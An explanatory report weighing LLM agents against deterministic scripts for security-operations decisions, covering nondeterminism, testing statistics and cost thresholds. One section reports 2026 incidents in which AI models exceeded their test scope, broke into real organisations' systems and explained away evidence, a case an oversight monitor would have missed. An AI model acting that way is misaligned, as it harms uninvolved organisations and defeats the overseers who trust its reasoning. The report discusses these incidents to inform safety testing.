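Bono's trial compared the agent only with manual work, and for a sceptic the main gap is the lack of a group using a script. Most of the gain came from filtering, and a rule-based filter that sorted the reported mail equally well would produce much the same gain. The results are good evidence that automatic sorting saves analysts' time, but they don't show whether the sorting needs an LLM.

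### What analysts use AI for

Thurner and colleagues asked seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red-team members and six managers or security chiefs where they thought LLMs would help. The interviews averaged 79 minutes. Each participant listed possible uses, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow for one of them, and then argued against that workflow. The interviewers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation.

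The researchers identified 15 uses in the interviews and grouped them into security engineering, detection, incident analysis, incident response, communication and knowledge. Participants rated incident reports and summaries of threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) as both useful and feasible. One engineer's SOC was testing LLM-written reports at the time of the interview and later put them into production. Many participants also valued help with unfamiliar logs and systems. They considered drafting messages for executives feasible but only modestly useful.

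Participants rated incident analysis and anomaly detection low on feasibility, and most didn't want to hand them over. One objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms", and another that a SOC produces far too many logs to pass through an LLM. Triage fell in between. Participants thought it feasible and valuable if the model could consult past alerts, though most wanted the model to assist an analyst, not replace one. These are the opinions of volunteers, mostly from western Europe, and not measurements of what the models can do.

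*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey that summarises the results, 31% of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or generating commands and 22% concerned writing or editing text. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations.

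Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from Australia's national science agency, also reports that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. However, they had little opportunity to delegate, because GPT-4 ran in a browser window without access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy kept confidential data out of it. Analysts found the model useful as an on-demand explainer, a role a script can't easily fill, but the study can't show whether they would trust an agent that gathers the evidence itself.

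### AI against other automated defenders

A fair test of the sceptic's argument would give an AI system and a carefully maintained script the same attacks and the same information. Simulations come closest to this. In CAGE Challenge 4, five software defenders protect a simulated network against an attacker while simulated employees try to work. The defenders can inspect a computer, plant a decoy, remove malicious programs, restore a machine or block traffic. They lose points when employees can't use the network's services, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

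Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, compared LLM defenders with defenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error over many simulated attacks. Across several kinds of attacker, a team running on GPT-4o-mini scored worse than the trained team, averaging −2,547 points against −493. It also took about 104 times as long (4,705 seconds against 45). Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting important services, the LLM team scored worse than no defenders would have. The LLM defenders sometimes misread messages from their teammates.

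The comparison put the LLMs at a disadvantage. Castro and colleagues used small models that newer ones have long overtaken, and ran only two episodes of each experiment. The trained team had practised in the simulator, while the instructions for the LLMs didn't mention the scoring. The researchers didn't tell the models that they were in a simulation, because they wanted realistic behaviour.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), a later audit, found another problem. The simulator silently discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy with its previous action. Castro and colleagues did not give their LLMs the option to wait. When they sorted one LLM defender's 499 decisions from a single episode into groups, the common theme in one group of 101 was ordering an inspection while a decoy was still being set up. The simulator would have discarded any such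 order. Some of the LLMs' poor performance may therefore be due to how the experiment connected them to the simulator.

CAGE scores are also hard to compare. Rice and colleagues ran the same trained defender several times on the same 100 scenarios, and its average score varied by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the challenge's public leaderboard. None of the five published results tables that Rice and colleagues checked gave all four basic details: which version of the defender ran, how the researchers sampled its decisions, what they scored and which attacker it faced.

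Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule that restores any computer the attacker controls. When the rule sent orders only to idle defenders, it scored 5.5 points below KEEP, one of the leading trained defenders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the rule read the attacker's position directly from the simulator, which no real SOC can do, and KEEP continued to act whenever the rule had nothing to restore. The result therefore doesn't show how a script working from ordinary alerts would perform. Fixed playbooks already isolate and rebuild computers in production without a person, according to Rice and colleagues, who know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that does so.

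Researchers are also combining LLMs with reinforcement learning. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses an LLM to guide the training of a defender on two earlier CAGE challenges. This might give the defender some of the LLM's general knowledge, but the paper still compares learned systems with each other, not with a script.

Newer benchmarks resemble SOC work more closely. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests incident analysis and alert triage in 11 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. *SIR-Bench* (2026) contains 794 cases based on 129 patterns from anonymised incidents. It gives an agent credit for finding evidence beyond what the alert contained, because an agent can reach the right verdict without investigating properly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five ways of organising an LLM agent's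 reasoning, giving each system one alert and a live log database to search. It warns that tool access alone doesn't make an investigation reliable.

Benchmarks like these can help a buyer choose between AI systems, but the sceptic needs to see a good playbook tested alongside those systems. No published study appears to have tested an LLM agent and a well-maintained set of rules on the same SOC alerts. Without that comparison, neither side can say how much of an agent's success a script could have matched.

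### AI as a writer of rules

An organisation can also use AI to write rules and leave the live decisions to a script. In the gateway case, the agent's finding could become a permanent exception:

```
if the second address is the client's gateway
        and the device is a laptop the company issued:
    do not lock the account
    record the reason in the ticket
```

Once the organisation has tested and approved these lines like any other change to the script, the script handles the gateway without AI. The model may still draft a bad rule, but people have a chance to catch the mistake before it locks anyone out, which answers much of the sceptic's worry about uncertainty.

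AI could also reduce the maintenance that makes playbooks expensive. It could draft a repair when a vendor renames a field, or suggest an exception after analysts have dismissed the same alert 20 times. But Ollmann's warning about accumulating playbooks still applies.

There is little evidence on how well LLMs write detection rules. The engineers in Thurner and colleagues' study described writing these rules as slow and laborious, and some had tried using LLMs for it. One said that the model didn't know the particular products and mixed things up. Participants reported mixed results with search queries, a related task. A security chief praised the query writer built into his company's log system, while others found that general-purpose models often produced incorrect queries. A wrong detection rule can do more damage than a wrong query because it keeps generating false positives until someone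 corrects it.

The benefit also depends on someone reviewing the rule before it takes effect. One analyst described a policy requiring at least two people to approve a playbook before release. *COHORT* (2026) mentions Agent-NIRS, an LLM-based system that generates firewall rules from intrusion alerts. If a system like that applied each new rule immediately, the AI would in effect be deciding whom to block, even though a conventional firewall did the blocking.

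People also cannot write a rule for a case they do not yet understand. Nobody knew that the gateway needed an exception until someone connected the helpdesk ticket with the client's setup guide. Without that exception, the script would have locked the employee out for an hour.

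## What changes when a probabilistic system makes the decision?

An agent that read the helpdesk ticket might have spared the employee that hour. The usual objection to letting an agent decide is that AI is probabilistic, while scripts are deterministic. According to ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic*, Dean Sysman of the security company Axonius told a 2026 conference that security teams are used to deterministic machines and unpredictable people, and that AI behaves like both. CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*, an opinion piece by another security company's chief executive, argues that safety certification relies on testable systems with predictable outcomes. The practitioner who told Thurner and colleagues that one cannot "roll the dice" on alarms raised a similar concern.

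The word "deterministic" covers several properties here, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### Four properties

The table applies four of these properties to the Dublin–Warsaw sign-ins.

| Property | Meaning | The script | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | The same input gives the same output | Locks the account every time, given the same records and location database | May cancel the sessions on one run and close the alert on the next |
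| Predictable | Someone can tell the output beforehand | An engineer can work out 5,400 km/h on paper and know that the account will lock | Past runs give an idea of what it will do, but no certainty |
| Specified | A written rule sets out what should happen | At least 500 km and 800 km/h | "Contain accounts that look stolen" leaves the agent to judge what looks stolen |
| Explainable afterwards | Someone can establish why it happened | Both conditions were true | The log shows what the agent looked up, but its stated reason may not be the real cause |

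Repeatability is different from predictability. Programs that scramble passwords for storage produce the same result from the same password every time, yet nobody can guess that result without running the program. A casino can't foresee a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it can forecast a month's takings fairly well. Similarly, an agent whose individual verdicts vary may still have a steady error rate over thousands of alerts, which helps the manager of the SOC more than it helps an employee who is locked out.

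A specification makes it possible to call an outcome a fault. If the script locks an account at 790 km/h, anyone can prove that it has a bug by pointing to the line with the threshold, but two experienced analysts may disagree about whether the agent was wrong to lock the same account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that provable enforcement needs a formally specified policy. This is hard to arrange for agents because they turn a broad request directly into tool calls, with no intermediate layer where a precise rule could apply.

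### Why an LLM's answers vary

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

```
probability of token i = exp(score of i / T)
                         divided by
                         the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens
```

T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 45%.

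The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. At a temperature of 1, this agent would choose an action other than looking up the order in more than a third of runs. The software adds the chosen token to the text the model uses to calculate the next one, so a small difference can grow. In a chatbot the difference may only change the wording, but in an agent it may lead to a different tool call, different evidence and a different verdict.

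Sampling is the easiest source of variation to control. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so restarting it from the same state produces the same draws. An operator can also set the temperature to zero, which normally makes the software choose the highest-scoring token every time. But the answers may still vary, because the scores can change slightly.

This happens because computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, other customers' traffic can therefore affect which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical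 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also affect the output. In models that reason at length before answering, a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Thinking Machines Lab asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but an agent given the same alert repeatedly could vary in the same way, closing it on some runs and locking an account on others.

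Other variation comes from outside the model. If a colleague files the ticket about the Polish gateway at 09:30, an agent that investigates at 09:25 has less evidence than one that investigates at 09:35. A script that read tickets would have the same problem, but an agent consults more sources, so two of its runs are less likely to have the same input. The vendor may also update the model between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws doesn't stop a web page or database from changing.

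The amount of variation differs greatly between systems. Most of the measurements in security concern programs that look for dangerous code, not agents that triage sign-ins:

- *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an LLM at temperature zero to classify 200 "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Eleven verdicts changed between runs, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the prompt.
- *The History Is the Detector* (2026) scanned the same software ten times. Of 8,115 possible flaws, 93.1% got the same verdict every time, but the number of reported flaws ranged from 125 to 147.
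- *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) repeated each of 26 prompts ten times with several Claude models. On average, about 81% of the runs agreed with the most common verdict.
- *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran its detectors three times. Two of them changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the skills in one collection.

The detectors' overall accuracy scores in that last study were mostly stable even though the errors moved from one item to another, so a buyer who saw only the average would miss the problem. For incident analysis, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* reports relatively little variation between runs for two models on most kinds of task.

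Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem of inconsistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general assistant tasks, running each task five times. An agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for that task. Five successes out of five score 1, as do five failures, since an agent can be consistently wrong. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but some models don't offer that setting, so sampling may account for part of the variation.

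### Repeatable decisions without a rule

Thinking Machines Lab then restored repeatability by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the new code had not been heavily optimised. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is a "tractable engineering problem". It also describes another method that limits the slowdown mainly to requests that need reproducibility, which would suit a SOC that wants repeatable decisions only when an agent may lock someone out.

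An organisation can replay a decision exactly if it runs its own model this way, keeps the same version and saves everything the agent read. When the employee complains, an investigator can repeat the run, then run it again without the helpdesk ticket to see whether the verdict changes. The result is better evidence of what caused the lock than the reasons the agent gives when asked.

Even so, the replay can't establish whether the agent should have locked the account. If the agent locks it on all 1,000 runs, there is still no written condition to check that result against. The replay also covers only the saved input, whereas a rule covers inputs that nobody has tried yet. Nobody knows what the agent would have done if the colleague had written "Polish proxy" instead of "Polish gateway", and Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions without changing their meaning still affects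 many models' results.

The organisation could write a policy and include it in the agent's instructions. That would give people a standard for judging the agent, but the agent might not follow it. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested this on 200 incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed actions that broke the policy in 36% of runs without the policy in its prompt and in 87% of runs with it. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 54% and 47%. When *SOCpilot* repeated the evaluation three times, the share of incidents with a violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%, so the decisions were highly repeatable as a group even though most incidents involved a violation. Newer models may do better.

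### Rules misfire and people disagree

The script has all four properties and still locks out innocent employees. In the test set of *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 1,022 of the 1,247 alerts from standard detection tools (82%) were harmless. One rule that flags successful logins to a mail server produced 433 alerts, none of them part of an attack. People therefore have to check whether a rule is any good, as well as using the specification to check whether the software followed it.

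People also lack most of the properties that critics find missing in AI. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts working unaided missed about a fifth of the attacks, and no written rule determined which ones. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that the quality of incident reports varies because analysts dislike writing them. A SOC that lets an experienced analyst lock accounts already accepts decisions it can't fully specify or repeat.

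This weakens the sceptic's objection when the agent would replace an analyst. The objection is stronger when the agent would replace a working script, because the organisation would lose properties it already has. The dice comparison is also misleading, since a model's mistakes can follow a pattern. In *SOCpilot*, the models proposed restoring a computer 431 times when the human responses they were compared with did not, and omitted resetting administrators' passwords 515 times when the human responses included it. Random choices would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided difference, and a SOC can look for patterns like this before giving an agent any authority.

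### What a clean test proves

An engineer can test the travel rule at its limits by trying 499 and 500 km, then 799 and 800 km/h. The rule's result changes only at those limits, so a few well-chosen tests cover nearly everything it can do. An agent has no written limits to test, so testers have to give it a sample of cases and estimate how often it will go wrong on others.

Suppose an agent handles 300 test alerts without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates it is smaller. The error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives approximately the same limit.

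| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect score on 300 test alerts is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, which would mean 100 wrong decisions a month at 10,000 alerts a month. The limit is higher for missed attacks because fewer of the test alerts are attacks. If 12% of them are, as in Microsoft's sample of reported emails, the test contains only 36 attacks, and a perfect score on those is compatible with missing up to 8% of attacks.

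The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the ones the agent will handle later. Three hundred versions of the Dublin–Warsaw alert would provide much less information than 300 different alerts. Results from one company's sign-ins may not apply to a company whose staff mostly use VPNs, and a model update can make the old result outdated. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, with reworded instructions and altered data formats.

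Attackers also write some of what a defending AI reads and can use it to try to steer the AI's decisions. Several of Thurner and colleagues' participants raised this risk without being asked. A determined attacker could therefore cause more errors than the rate measured on ordinary alerts. The same is true of the script, which a thief can evade by waiting.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* shows that whether an agent catches an attack can depend on design details that a buyer never sees. Its five agent designs all ran on GPT-4.1, yet they missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. All five caught the same 32 alerts and missed the same 26, so the outcome for the other 167 depended on the design. One agent reviewed its own verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes but turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

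The agents also failed in a predictable way, often closing an alert when their searches found nothing, even if they had searched in the wrong place. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, so testing a probabilistic system can lead to large improvements.

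But the seven alerts that AIDA missed included all three from one attack technique, scanning for running services. Three cases are too few to establish a weakness, but if there is one, the low overall error rate would hide it. AIDA also did well on a second simulated attack, missing one attack alert in a set of 337 alerts, but both tests came from the same family of datasets. The paper calls for tests on data collected independently from other SOCs.

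An agent could make up for some of its errors by referring doubtful cases to an analyst, if it could tell which cases were doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did, but that the models have improved less steadily at telling their successes from their failures. In one of AIDA's investigations, the first agent was 95% confident that a series of harmless logins was an attack, and only the later review prevented a false alarm.

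### When models left their assigned scope

In 2026, several AI models acted outside their assigned scope during security tests. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in July that OpenAI models had gone beyond their intended test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of their instructions specified which systems were in scope. OpenAI and Anthropic had both deliberately run the tests without the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

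Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing the exercise and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

The investigation also shows how hard it can be to explain a model's decision afterwards. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, which they had stated repeatedly in their written reasoning. In September, the company said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. When it reran parts of the most serious incident with edited evidence, making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model, Claude Mythos 5, did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic also found that one type of AI monitor would have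 missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning.

Another model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it continued attacking in most reruns, so that transcript alone would have been falsely reassuring. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem either, because none had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with an exercise that could not be solved within its scope.

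These agents were instructed to break into something, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A SOC agent that reviews sign-ins and can lock accounts has a different task and fewer tools. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. A SOC therefore can't use these incidents to estimate how often a defensive agent would lock the wrong account or exceed its permissions.

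These incidents show that a capable model may pursue a task past an unwritten limit. A defensive agent with administrator privileges and an instruction to "stop the intrusion" could, for example, shut down a supplier's connection that it had no authority to touch. Newer models overstep such limits less often in Anthropic's tests, but they still do it. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

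Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. A SOC could test its own agent similarly by giving it an alert that it can resolve only by changing a system outside its permissions, and counting how often it stops and asks an analyst.

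## When is it worth acting without waiting for a person?

An agent that stops to ask an analyst gives a real intruder more time, while one that acts at once will sometimes cut off an innocent employee. A SOC can compare these risks with simple arithmetic if it estimates how likely an alert is to be real, what a wrong action costs, and how much damage an intruder does while the agent waits. The dollar amounts and error rates in the worked examples below are illustrative, and a company would have to substitute its own.

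### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 100,000 sign-ins a day, and thieves make 10 of them with hijacked accounts. A rule catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,990 honest sign-ins, or about 100. Only nine of its roughly 109 daily alerts, or about 8%, are real.

The share of sign-ins that are attacks, here one in 10,000, is called the base rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson (2000) argued that people tend to ignore it when they judge how likely an alarm is to be real. His example was a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

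Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With one false alarm for every 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 events. Reducing false alarms increases the share of real alarms much more than catching more attacks does. In the sign-in example, catching all ten hijacked accounts would raise that share from 8% to 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%.

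Axelsson worried mainly that the people reading the alarms would stop trusting them. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Automatic enforcement removes that problem, but the company then locks 100 innocent people out of their accounts every day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding.

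Real SOCs sort through far larger volumes. The security company CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service picks out more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). This works out to roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads. The ratio isn't a false-alarm rate, since many leads may belong to the same intrusion and nobody proposed to lock an account over each one, but a system that acted on raw leads would still be wrong almost every time.

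Now suppose an AI system reviews the rule's 109 alerts. It keeps 90% of the real ones and clears 95% of the false ones.

| | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share that are real | Attacks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Rule with AI review | 8.1 | 5 | 62% | 1.9 |

The review makes an alert much more trustworthy but almost doubles the number of missed attacks. An analyst or a scoring script with the same error rates would produce the same table.

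The 62% depends as much on the share of the company's alerts that are real as on the AI. In a test where half the alerts were real, 95% of the alerts the same system kept would be real. At a company with only one hijacked sign-in a day, that figure would be 14%. A buyer therefore can't assume that the precision from a vendor's test will hold in its own SOC.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C the loss caused by acting on a false alert, and S the loss prevented by acting now on a real one. S excludes damage that the company would suffer either way, because that damage doesn't affect the choice.

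```
expected loss from acting now = (1 - p) × C
expected loss from not acting = p × S

act when   p × S > (1 - p) × C
that is,   p > C / (C + S)
```

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the same formula to decide whether to escalate or close an alert. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is a 1/11 probability of an attack, or about 9%. A SOC that waited until an attack was more likely than not would escalate far too rarely.

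Locking the wrong account might cost $100, mostly in the employee's lost time and a call to the helpdesk. Promptly locking a hijacked account might save $20,000. Locking is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the account is hijacked exceeds 100/20,100, or about 0.5%. Since 8% of the plain rule's alerts are real, the company should lock every account the rule flags, without using AI or asking anyone. On an average day it would lose $10,000 to wrongful locks and avert $180,000 of theft.

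Adding the AI review would lose money here, because it would prevent 95 wrongful locks a day, worth $9,500, but let through an extra 0.9 thieves a day, at a cost of $18,000. An alert that the AI has cleared still has about a 0.9% chance of being real, which is above the 0.5% threshold for locking. The review starts to pay only if a wrongful lock costs more than about $190. A company with 100 angry employees a day might well decide that each wrongful lock costs more than that, but on the original figures the sceptic is right to prefer the script.

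Isolating a payment server is a harder decision. Suppose a wrongful isolation costs $200,000 and a correct one saves $300,000, so isolation is worthwhile if it has more than a 40% chance of being correct. Assume also that alerts about the server are as reliable as those about sign-ins. With the rule alone, the chance is 8%, and acting would lose the company about $159,000 per alert on average. After the AI review, the chance is 62%, and acting would gain it about $109,000. The AI review therefore makes automatic isolation worthwhile.

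A SOC can often ask an analyst before acting, an option the comparison so far has left out. If the analyst can answer in ten minutes, and an intruder would do $30,000 of damage in that time, acting at once prevents $30,000 of damage rather than $300,000. The probability of a real intrusion needed to justify acting at once then rises to 200,000/230,000, or 87%. At a probability of 62%, waiting costs about $19,000 per alert on average, while acting immediately costs $76,000. This assumes that the analyst gets the answer right, which is far from certain.

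| Action | C | S | Act above | Rule alone (8%) | With AI review (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock an account | $100 | $20,000 | 0.5% | Lock | Lock |
| Isolate the server, nobody available | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% | Leave it running | Isolate |
| Isolate the server, analyst answers in ten minutes | $200,000 | $30,000 | 87% | Ask | Ask |

Microsoft's stated standard of 99% precision for automatic containment would clear even the last threshold, if it held for a server like this one.

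The right threshold can also change with the time of day. At three in the morning, there may be no analyst to ask. A wrongful isolation might also cost only $50,000 because there are fewer customers to lose, which would lower the threshold to 14%. The company could reasonably let the AI isolate the server at night and require approval during the day.

Intruders seem to prefer nights and weekends. *Nowhere, man* (2026), an analysis of 661 cases by the security company Sophos, found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Those hours make up about 70% of the week, so the preference is weaker than the 88% suggests. The pattern is stronger late at night. In a set of 321 cases with known times, 37% of attacks began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., a sixth of the day.

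### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, a $300 million loss is exactly a thousand times worse than a $300,000 loss, even if the larger one would close the company. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's Mandiant unit, reports that ransomware groups now deliberately attack backups and the systems that run many servers at once. Victims who can't restore their data must pay or rebuild. A company that might not survive this should act at a lower probability than the formula gives. By the same reasoning, it should be more certain before taking a defensive action it can't undo, such as killing a process whose memory holds the only evidence.

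When an action is easy to undo, the SOC can also let the AI act first and have an analyst review it afterwards. Suppose the $200,000 cost of wrongly isolating the server comes from four hours offline, at $50,000 an hour. If an analyst checks the case and reconnects the server after ten minutes, the mistake costs about $8,300. The threshold for isolating first is then 22%, well below the AI's 62%. The 87% threshold applies only if most of the damage happens as soon as the server disconnects, for example because payments fail halfway through and staff spend days sorting them out.

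The formula also covers only one alert at a time, so it doesn't account for errors that share a cause. If wrongful locks happen independently, a company that averages 100 a day will almost never have 150. But if employees switch to a new VPN service and the AI misreads its addresses, the system may lock thousands of accounts in one morning. At $100 each, 5,000 locks come to $500,000, but the actual cost would be higher because the helpdesk couldn't cope and the people who could fix the problem might be locked out too.

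Suppose one system makes 100 wrongful locks every day, and another makes none for a year and then 36,500 in a day. Both have the same average error rate and get the same answer from the formula, but only the second shuts the company down. Scripts also carry this risk, as do security updates like the one that crashed Windows computers in July 2024. Analysts who work separately are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. A company can limit the damage by capping automatic actions per hour, but it can't find the right cap from an average error rate.

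The formula also depends on a trustworthy probability. A system is well calibrated if, among the alerts it scores at 60%, about 60% are real. Suppose the AI reports 62% for a group of server alerts of which only 30% are real. The company would isolate the server each time, because 62% is above the 40% threshold, and would lose an average of $50,000 per alert.

Engineers can often correct the scores by checking past scores against how the alerts turned out. If alerts scored at 90% were real only 60% of the time, the SOC can treat a future 90% as 60%. Someone has to find out whether each past alert was real, including a sample of those the AI closed. The correction can go out of date when the vendor changes the model or the base rate shifts.

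Chowdhury and Tanvir tested corrected scores in a simulation using a public dataset of network traffic. They compared three policies:

- Escalate any alert with an uncorrected score of at least 50%.
- Escalate only at an uncorrected score of 70% or more, to imitate analysts who put too much trust in the scores.
- Correct the scores, then escalate at the cost-based threshold of 9%.

In the reported simulation, the cost-based policy reduced losses by orders of magnitude. However, no analysts took part, and the policies differed in their thresholds as well as their scores. Because a missed attack counted as ten times worse than a false alarm, much of the gain could have come from escalating more alerts. The simulation is therefore better evidence for choosing a threshold by cost than for the value of calibration.

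Finally, attackers can change the numbers once they know how the system works. Axelsson noted that vendors can't keep a commercial product's detection patterns secret, and that capable intruders will vary their methods to avoid them. In the largest test he reviewed, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an alarm system while the building is in normal use, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react to an alarm.

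An attacker can also use false alarms against an automatic system. If someone plants 20 harmless events a day that the AI mistakes for attacks, the share of its alerts that are real falls from 62% to 24%, below the 40% threshold for isolating the server. If the company keeps isolating it, the attacker can take the server offline without breaking in. If the company turns automatic isolation off, the response to the next real attack has to wait for an analyst.

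### How fast do intruders move?

People who favour automatic action usually argue that intruders now move too fast for people to respond in time. In the formula, a faster intruder does more damage during the ten-minute wait, which raises S and lowers the threshold.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell security products and investigate attacks for their customers. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their movement into other systems. The average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, reports that the fastest intruders went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026),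 that figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions and was 285 minutes the previous year.

| Source | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to movement into other systems | 29 minutes on average |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft, fastest quarter | 72 minutes |
| Kutscher | First access to hand-off to a second criminal group | 22 seconds (median) |
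| Kutscher | Time an intruder goes undetected | 14 days (median) |
| Sophos | First access to an attempt on the central directory of accounts | 3.4 hours (median) |
| Sophos | Start of attack to data theft | About 79 hours |

The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 22-second figure measures the hand-off of access from one group of attackers to another, which took more than eight hours in 2022. Google Cloud (2026) says a hand-off this fast makes human-speed triage obsolete. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the hand-off needs no further work. The second group can then start at once, but the figure doesn't measure how soon it steals or encrypts anything. Kutscher advises treating minor malware alerts as urgent, because a second group may be about to use the same access.

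The companies also see different victims. About 84% of the organisations in Sophos's data have fewer than 1,000 employees. All these figures come from cases that a security company investigated, so they may leave out attacks that a customer's own staff stopped in the first minute.

Automatic containment can't start until something raises an alert. An intruder who goes unnoticed for 14 days has already had plenty of time to act before anyone could approve or refuse a response, and the median time to detection in espionage cases is 122 days. The travel rule in the Dublin–Warsaw case runs only every 30 minutes, so a company might gain more by running it continuously than by saving the ten minutes an analyst takes to answer.

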